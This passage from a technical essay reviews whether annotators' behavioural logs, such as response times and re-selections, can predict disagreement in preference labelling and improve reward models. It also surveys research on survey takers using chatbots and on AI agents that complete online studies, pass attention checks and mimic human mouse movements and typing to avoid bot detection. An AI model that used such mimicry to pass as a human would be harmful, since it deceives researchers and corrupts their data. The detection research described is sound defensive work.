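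There is little direct evidence of how preference annotators react to monitoring. The closest is *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which surveyed 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy in mid-2025. The consent form said that typing, clicks and mouse movements would be recorded, yet 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants who took the ordinary version of the survey showed signs of using a language model. The recording evidently didn't deter them, but Xu and Malkin paid everyone, even those suspected of using one, so the result doesn't show what people do when their pay is at stake.

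In another version, the page blocked copying and pasting. Of the 51 Mechanical Turk workers who took it, about 14% left no keystroke data, which never happened in the other versions. Xu and Malkin suspect that these workers had altered or disabled the script. Also, 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Estimated use of language models fell, but the data were no better.

The simplest protection is to keep behavioural signals out of decisions about pay and future work, and to tell annotators so. If they believe it, they have no reason to fake the signals. A company that also uses logs to catch fraud should say which events it checks. For example, it could screen for pasted text and promise never to penalise anyone for re-selecting.

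#### Consent and privacy

Cursor and keystroke logs can reveal more than an annotator expects, including deleted sentences or private text pasted by mistake. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers logs that can be linked to an identifiable person, even if only by a worker number. It requires a lawful basis and a stated purpose, and it limits the data to what that purpose needs. Consent is harder to rely on when annotators are employees, who may not feel free to refuse.

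A study of re-selections probably needs only the times of the choices, not every keystroke. Storing only summaries protects privacy further, but then no one can later recalculate a signal with a different definition or investigate a suspicious session. Keeping the raw log for a short time is a reasonable compromise.

### Annotators who ask a language model

An annotator can copy both responses into a chatbot, ask which is better and click the answer. The log then contains a visit to another window and a single selection, so the annotator looks sure even though they may have had no opinion. The time spent on the item mostly reflects how long the chatbot took.

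Xu and Malkin flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted using AI. Preference annotators often have nothing to paste, because they answer by clicking. Copying an entire response would still be suspicious, but an annotator could take a screenshot instead.

Other events were much less useful. Suspected users clicked about as often as everyone else, 71.8 times against 69.1. Xu and Malkin also tried flagging anyone who left the window at least as many times as there were open questions. This rule was right for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have been right for 76.9%, because only 46 of the 199 were suspects. Their figures imply that the rule caught 24 of the 46 and wrongly flagged 18 other people.

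Suspected users took longer, with a median of 606 seconds against 372 for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. This contradicts the common belief that fast completion identifies them. However, 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing the platforms.

Estimates of how common chatbot use is in online research vary widely. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used a keystroke tool to check whether participants could have typed their answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a 2026 study funded by Prolific that used the company's own detector.

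| Study | Participants or responses | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 people on Mechanical Turk | 84% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | 928 people on Prolific | About 9% |
| Prolific's study, in Retraction Watch | About 4,800 responses from 12 companies | Under 1% |
| Prolific's study, in Retraction Watch | 400 responses from Mechanical Turk | About 16% |

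Part of the variation comes from what the studies counted. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from a language model, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that run their own accounts on a platform. Keystroke tools mainly catch people who get help. Rothschild and colleagues argue that nobody has shown agents running undetected accounts at scale, though one author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

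All these figures come from surveys with written answers. Clicking a preference takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so annotators may be less tempted to use a chatbot. But reading two long responses properly takes a minute or more, and a chatbot would save them that time.

The labels may not show that a worker secretly used a language model. Nakamura and colleagues found that language models agreed with trained human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A worker who used a model might therefore look unusually reliable. Two workers who used the same model would also tend to agree, even on items they would otherwise have labeled differently.

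Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, the share of people suspected of using AI fell from 8% to zero, but with only 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance. Supervised in-house annotation offers more control but costs more.

### Software agents

AI agents can now complete online studies with no person making the choices. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built agents on three small open models and ran them through a test survey 600 times. All three passed the attention checks on the survey's text and image pages every time. Attention checks still catch careless people, but passing them no longer shows that a person took the survey.

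Many browsing agents leave unusual logs. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students on tasks such as booking a flight. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, jumped to a button without moving the cursor across the page, or scrolled in instant leaps. A classifier trained on the logs detected all seven agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a web security company, caught only one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that agents mostly used keyboard controls, but one, Skyvern, moved the mouse much as a person would.

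These differences may not last. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* describes an agent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that simulates reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. Such an agent could produce hesitation and re-selections that don't reflect any human doubt.

Unusual response times are weak evidence of a bot. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that bots might have entered one of their datasets, based on patterns in response times. Andrey Chetverikov compared the data with an offline dataset from a similar task and concluded in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that the concern was unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team accepted that their markers were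 insufficient, but showed videos of agents completing three behavioural experiments.

Detectors that combine several clues do better, but when agents are rare, the people wrongly flagged can outnumber the agents caught. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, looked for patterns across a participant's written answers, such as unusually uniform length. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people, their method caught 27.7% of agents. Among 1,000 participants including 50 agents, it would flag about 14 agents and 48 people. Prolific's detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 by people. With only 124 surveys from people, though, its true false-positive rate could still be over 2%, which is more than the share it flagged outside Mechanical Turk.

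A more promising approach is to check whether someone's times vary with the text as a person's would. Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues, in *Of Bots and Men*, had an agent read sentences by choosing the next word from two options. Its average speed and accuracy resembled people's, but it didn't slow down at a point in the sentence where people do. A classifier trained only on human data caught every agent, but about two in three of those it flagged were people. Adding a second classifier, trained on both people and agents, removed these false alarms. It still caught 90% of agents after the researchers told them to imitate the human patterns.

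Preference researchers could similarly look for annotators whose times don't rise on longer or harder items. But removing those annotators before testing whether time predicts disagreement would bias the test toward finding that it does, because only annotators whose times follow difficulty would remain. Screening on separate items and reporting the results with and without the exclusions would show how much the screening affects them.

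## What can the signals be used for?

Researchers first logged crowd workers' behaviour to catch bad work. In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) logged what Mechanical Turk workers did during three tasks: ticking the nouns in a list of words, tagging images, and answering questions about a passage. They tried to predict the quality of each submission from its log alone.

For the nouns, a submission passed if at least 80% of its answers were right. A model that used scrolling, mouse movement and the gap between reported and actual working time predicted this correctly for 78% of submissions, compared with 63% for assuming that every submission passed. For the images, a model detected cheating with 93% accuracy, but assuming that nobody cheated would have been 85% accurate because only 17 of the 114 submissions involved cheating. For the reading questions, the correlation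 between predicted and actual scores was only 0.26.

The logs seem to have mostly reflected how careful each annotator was rather than how hard the items were. Only 21 people did the noun task, and adding the annotator's identity to the model's inputs raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.33 to 0.89.

### Predicting correct labels from new workers

Goyal and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a worker's relevance judgement matched an expert's, and also tested it on workers whose logs were not in the training data. They had logs for 3,984 judgements by 106 workers. The judgements belong to WebCrowd25K, the collection that Kutlu and colleagues used to study excerpts.

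| Information used | Accuracy, known workers | Accuracy, new workers |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "correct") | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Worker's past accuracy | 69.6% | Not available |
| Totals, such as clicks and time | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| Short sequences of events | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Past accuracy and sequences | 70.3% | Not available |

For new workers, predictions based on behaviour beat the constant guess by 3.2 percentage points. For known workers, their record predicted better than their behaviour, and adding behaviour to the record gained only 0.7 points. The results also depended on the model, as a single decision tree, similar to the one Rzeszotarski and Kittur had used, did worse than the constant guess.

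In *Your cursor reveals*, Lo and Lim (2023) reached nearly 75% accuracy on a different search task with 51 workers. Their best model combined general browsing behaviour with features designed to capture whether the worker had understood the content.

Goyal and colleagues then weighted each label's vote in proportion to its predicted chance of being correct, and ignored the labels with the lowest chances. This gave the right answer for 72.0% of search results, compared with 64.9% for a majority vote and 66.7% for a standard method that estimates each worker's reliability from the labels.

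The gain is surprisingly large for such a weak predictor. Just over half of the 2,294 search results had only one label, so weighting couldn't change the outcome for those. If the figures cover all the results, accuracy on the other 1,124 must have risen by more than 14 points. The same workers could also appear in both the training and test data, so the gain would probably be smaller for a developer with new workers.

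### Why correctness is a different target

These studies count a label as correct if it matches an expert's. A label is undisputed if other annotators would choose it too. Suppose every annotator has the same chance of answering a two-option question correctly.

| Chance that each annotator is right | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|
| 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 82% |

The last row is a trick question that nearly everyone gets wrong, so annotators agree as often as they do on an easy question. The medicines pair could be like this if the more technical response is the worse one. A model that correctly predicted errors would flag such a question, but one that correctly predicted disagreement would not.

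For the cactus pair, there is no correct answer to predict. An expert's choice between the short response and the thorough one would only add one more person's taste. Even for search results, where experts' labels are the usual standard, Kutlu and colleagues sided with the experts in only about half of the disputes they examined.

Carelessness leads to both errors and disagreement, because random clicks are often wrong and often differ from other people's. The older studies were best at detecting carelessness, so their results are good evidence that logs can help find people who aren't trying, but much weaker evidence that logs can identify the items on which careful people will disagree.

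Weighting votes by predicted correctness would also be riskier in preference annotation. A model trained to recognise typical good work might give less weight to people who work in unusual ways, such as slow readers or keyboard users. If their tastes also differ, the weighted vote would be less representative than the unweighted one.

### Choosing items for another annotator

A developer rarely needs the same number of labels for every item. Goyal and colleagues tested an adaptive method that starts with one label per search result and uses the worker's log to estimate the chance that the label is correct. If this falls short of a target, set at 70% in their test, the method compares the expected benefit of another label with its cost, and either requests one or stops. After each new label it updates the estimate for the combined answer. For example, if three workers are each right 70% of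 the time, their majority vote is right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

of the time, assuming that their errors are independent.

The researchers simulated this process with labels they already had. The adaptive method used 3,626 labels instead of 3,984 (9% fewer) and got 67.4% of the search results right, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote over all the labels.

The saving in labels is less impressive than it sounds because most of the extra labels had little value. About 65.6% of individual labels were correct, so one random label per search result would have been nearly as accurate as the majority vote, with 42% fewer labels. A second label can't improve a plain majority vote between two options, since it either repeats the first or creates a tie. The small rise in accuracy is better evidence that behaviour helped, but on the 94 results with at least four labels, the adaptive method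 was less accurate than majority voting (64.5% against 68.0%).

A developer can also use the same estimates to choose which item to label next. When Goyal and colleagues always sent the next worker the search result with the least certain answer, accuracy rose steadily as labels came in. It fluctuated more when they went through the results in a fixed order. Choosing items by uncertainty is useful when the developer can afford a second label on only some of them.

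#### A simpler rule

A developer who wants the majority view of three annotators can collect fewer labels without using any logs. Two annotators judge every pair, and a third judges only those on which the first two disagree, since the third can't change the majority when the first two agree. At PreferRead's level of agreement, about 63%, this takes 2.37 labels per pair instead of 3, or 21% fewer.

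Behaviour can help only if it improves on a rule like this, most obviously by deciding which items need a second label. With the invented re-selection flag from the discussion of testing, 230 extra labels would find as many disputes as about 300 chosen at random. Including the first labels for all 1,000 items, the total would fall from about 1,300 to 1,230, a reduction of about 5%. With the rates estimated for loops in PreferRead, the reduction would be about 2%.

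Savings of this size might still be worthwhile for a company that buys millions of labels and already logs clicks, but they would hardly justify building a new interface. A strong signal would be worth much more, and would also help developers send difficult items to specialists, whose time is expensive.

Any such scheme should also send a small random sample of unflagged items to a second annotator. Otherwise the developer can't learn how much disagreement the signal misses. The sample also allows an unbiased estimate of overall agreement, which the flagged items alone would understate.

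### Training reward models on the strength of a preference

Behaviour could also improve a reward model without extra labels. A choice between two responses shows which one the annotator prefers but not by how much. Suppose Ana strongly prefers summary A to C and only slightly prefers A to B. She would probably also prefer B to C, even though she hasn't compared them. If fast choices indicate strong preferences, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, a reward model could learn the strength of her preferences from her response times.

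#### How ResponseRank works

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, developed a method that uses only the order of response times, not their exact lengths. It has three steps:

1. Group the comparisons by annotator, so that nobody's times compete with those of a faster or slower person. Each group can also be split by text length.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest. A fixed marker with a score of 0 goes at the bottom.
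3. Train the reward model so that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is largest for the comparisons at the top of the ranking.

The third step needs a formula for how well a set of gaps fits a ranking. The method treats the ranking as a series of draws in which a comparison with gap s has weight e^s, and the marker has weight 1. Suppose Ana made three choices, in 12, 20 and 45 seconds, and the reward model gives them gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5. The probability of drawing them in that order, before the marker, is

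e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.18

If the model gives the largest gap to the slowest choice and the smallest to the fastest, the probability falls to 0.03. Training therefore favours the first set of gaps. The standard Bradley-Terry method would score the two sets equally, because its score depends only on the size of each gap and whether it favours the response Ana chose, not on which choice was faster.

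The marker keeps the gaps positive, because a comparison with a negative gap would tend to fall below it. In a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, e^s / (e^s + 1), so a developer can mix choices with and without response times.

Using ranks also reduces the effect of interruptions. If Ana went to lunch during what was already her slowest choice, it would stay in last place even if it took 45 minutes. But if she went to lunch during her fastest choice, that choice would move to last place and every rank would be wrong.

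#### Simulated and real times

On synthetic data, ResponseRank matched the standard method with 61% to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues generated both the choices and the response times from formulas, including a drift-diffusion model, and gave each group of comparisons its own speed.

The benefit depended on how noisy the response times were. With 50 training comparisons and noise-free times, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.1%. With times from the drift-diffusion model, the most realistic of the three simulations, it rose only from 76.3% to 77.7%. Ranking all annotators' times together lowered accuracy in that simulation to 69.9%, well below the standard method without times. Grouping by annotator is therefore essential when people work at different speeds.

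The researchers also tried the method on MultiPref, which records how long annotators spent on each pair. They trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and compared several ways of ranking the pairs by strength. The table gives average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

| What determined the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (standard method) | 52.6% |
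| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own rating, "clear" or "slight" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Real response times were no better than a random order, and both were clearly worse than no ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation task was the cause, because the recorded time covered the whole task, including rating several qualities and justifying choices.

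The correlations support this pessimistic result. Within annotators, the typical correlation between response time and consensus was −0.08, so slower judgements went with only slightly less agreement. Response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length, and among texts of similar length, its correlation with consensus shrank to −0.05. Most of the little information in response times seems to have come from text length, which a developer can measure without timing annotators.

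Using agreement, by contrast, raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs, but calculating it took four annotators per pair. A developer who collected 70% as many pairs with four judgements each would pay for 2.8 times as many judgements. Agreement is more useful as something to predict from one annotator's log. If the predictions were good, the reward model might get much of the same benefit with only one judgement per pair.

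The prediction would have to be fairly good, because the reward model did worse than the standard one when the researchers shuffled half of the agreement values. Rankings of only two comparisons were much more robust to noise, so the researchers used them for response times, but they help less when the signal is clean.

#### Two methods that use exact times

*Preference Learning with Response Time* uses the response times themselves. In the drift-diffusion model with barriers at +1 and −1, the reward gap between two responses equals the average choice, counted as +1 or −1, divided by the average time. Using the times helps most when one response is far better than the other. People choose the better response 98.2% of the time when the gap is 2 and 99.97% of the time when it is 4. It would take a great many choices to tell those gaps apart, but the average time falls by almost half, from 0.48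 to 0.25 units.

Dividing by an estimated time is risky because any error in the estimate also distorts the reward. The method first makes rough estimates of the rewards and expected times, then fits the rewards again with a formula designed so that small errors in these estimates nearly cancel out. It did better than learning from choices alone, but only in simulations. Even for Pick-a-Pic, which has about 500,000 examples with real prompts and images, the researchers simulated the choices and times from another model's scores.

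Sun and colleagues tested their method on real response times. Their model is meant to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples of that person's choices, without further training. The data came from an existing experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. With 16 examples from people outside the training data, the model predicted choices with 70.5% accuracy with response times and 63.1% without them. With four examples, the difference was smaller, at 60.5% against 58.1%.

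The drift-diffusion model suits choosing a snack much better than comparing two essays. The researchers also asked participants to rate every food beforehand, and the model used those ratings.

| Test | Choices and times | Did the times help? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues, synthetic data | Simulated | Yes |
| *Preference Learning with Response Time*, images | Simulated | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, synthetic data | Simulated | Only for new kinds of people |
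| Sun and colleagues, foods | Real | Yes |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, MultiPref | Real | No |

Of these tests, only the last used people's judgements of language-model outputs.

#### Could re-selections replace time?

Sun and colleagues call for signals that are easier to collect than response time. Re-selection is an obvious candidate, and ResponseRank could use it with little change because the method only requires choices to be ordered. Within each annotator's group of choices, those without a re-selection would rank above those with one.

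Re-selections have one clear advantage over MultiPref's response times. If an annotator spends two minutes writing a justification after choosing, that adds to the response time but not to the number of re-selections. Longer texts may still lead to more re-selections, but probably less directly than to longer times.

Ties would be a bigger problem here than with response time. ResponseRank can't rank two comparisons with the same value against each other. If Ana re-selects once on 23 of 100 items and never on the rest, the method can form only 23 pairs, each matching an item where she re-selected with one where she didn't. For the other 54 items, the model learns only the direction of the preference, as in the standard method. Annotators' own "clear" or "slight" ratings had the same limitation. They left 33% of comparisons without a partner and improved the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6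 points, which could easily be due to chance.

A re-selection would also have to indicate a weak preference, which it doesn't when an annotator finds an error and switches firmly. Counting only returns to an earlier choice, such as B, D, B, might help, but these are rarer and would leave even more ties.

The methods that use exact times would need more work before they could use re-selections instead. They rely on a formula relating average time to the reward gap, and no equally established formula exists for the number of re-selections. Someone would first have to measure how that number changes as the difference in quality between two responses grows.

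A first test could log choices in an ordinary preference task and compare three reward models: one without rankings, one with rankings by re-selection, and one with the same rankings in random order. The random version is needed because the ranking method itself can affect the results. On MultiPref's own test data, random rankings raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.2%, although they contained no information about strength. A researcher who compared only re-selection rankings with the standard method could mistake such a gain for evidence that the signal works.

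### Predicting disagreement from the text alone

A developer can also try to predict disagreement before anyone has judged an item. This requires no logging, raises no privacy concerns, and makes planning easier, since the developer can assign five annotators to one item and two to another from the start.

In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained a network to predict how widely people's ratings of an online comment would vary. They used three collections of comments rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity, and a small language model turned each comment into a list of numbers for the network. Some versions of the network predicted the variance directly, while others predicted what share of people would choose each rating and calculated the variance from that. Both approaches worked about equally well.

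The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 for toxicity, up to 0.39 for offensiveness and up to 0.45 for hatefulness. If the values followed bell curves, the model would correctly identify which of two random comments had divided people more about 60% to 65% of the time. These figures probably understate how well the text predicts variance. Most comments in the toxicity data had only five ratings, so their measured variance was a rough estimate. The hatefulness data had about 11 ratings per comment, which may be one reason its predictions looked best.

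The model was worst at finding comments that split people into opposite camps. Zhang and Çöltekin measure this with an index,

2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

where the three terms are the shares of people who gave low, high and middle ratings. The index is 1 if half of the annotators choose each end of the scale, and 0 if nobody uses one of the ends. One tweet joked that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three people rated it offensive and three did not, which gives an index of 1. For comments with an index near 1, the model typically predicted about 0.4.

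Such comments were rare in the training data, and a few careless ratings could have made some comments look more divisive than they were. Zhang and Çöltekin also point out that opposition may depend on annotators' beliefs and experiences, which the text doesn't contain. Behavioural signals might not reveal these differences either, because people with firm but opposite beliefs have no reason to hesitate.

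#### How strong is the competition?

The predictions from text look better than most of the behavioural results (the corresponding figure for path length in PreferRead was only about 54%), but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A model can recognise offensive words, whereas disagreement about two chatbot responses can depend on small differences between them.

Disagreement is harder to predict from text for preference data than for offensive comments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on individual annotators' labels, and it was only somewhat better than guessing at identifying pairs with strong disagreement. Data on annotators' behaviour could therefore improve predictions more than the results for offensive comments suggest. But hesitation may not identify these pairs well either, because the annotators held firm opinions.

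Behaviour is most likely to improve on a text model's predictions when the difficulty isn't obvious from the text. For example, a text model may predict agreement on two equally fluent answers about tax law, while an annotator who knows the subject keeps returning to one clause. A developer who saw this in the log would have a reason to ask someone else. However, Zhang and Çöltekin used a small text model, and text models are improving quickly, so a signal that adds a little to today's predictions may add nothing to a stronger model's.

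A sensible system would use each item's text to decide how many annotators it gets at first, then adjust that number using the annotators' logs. The logs would be worth keeping only if they helped find disagreements that the text alone had not predicted.
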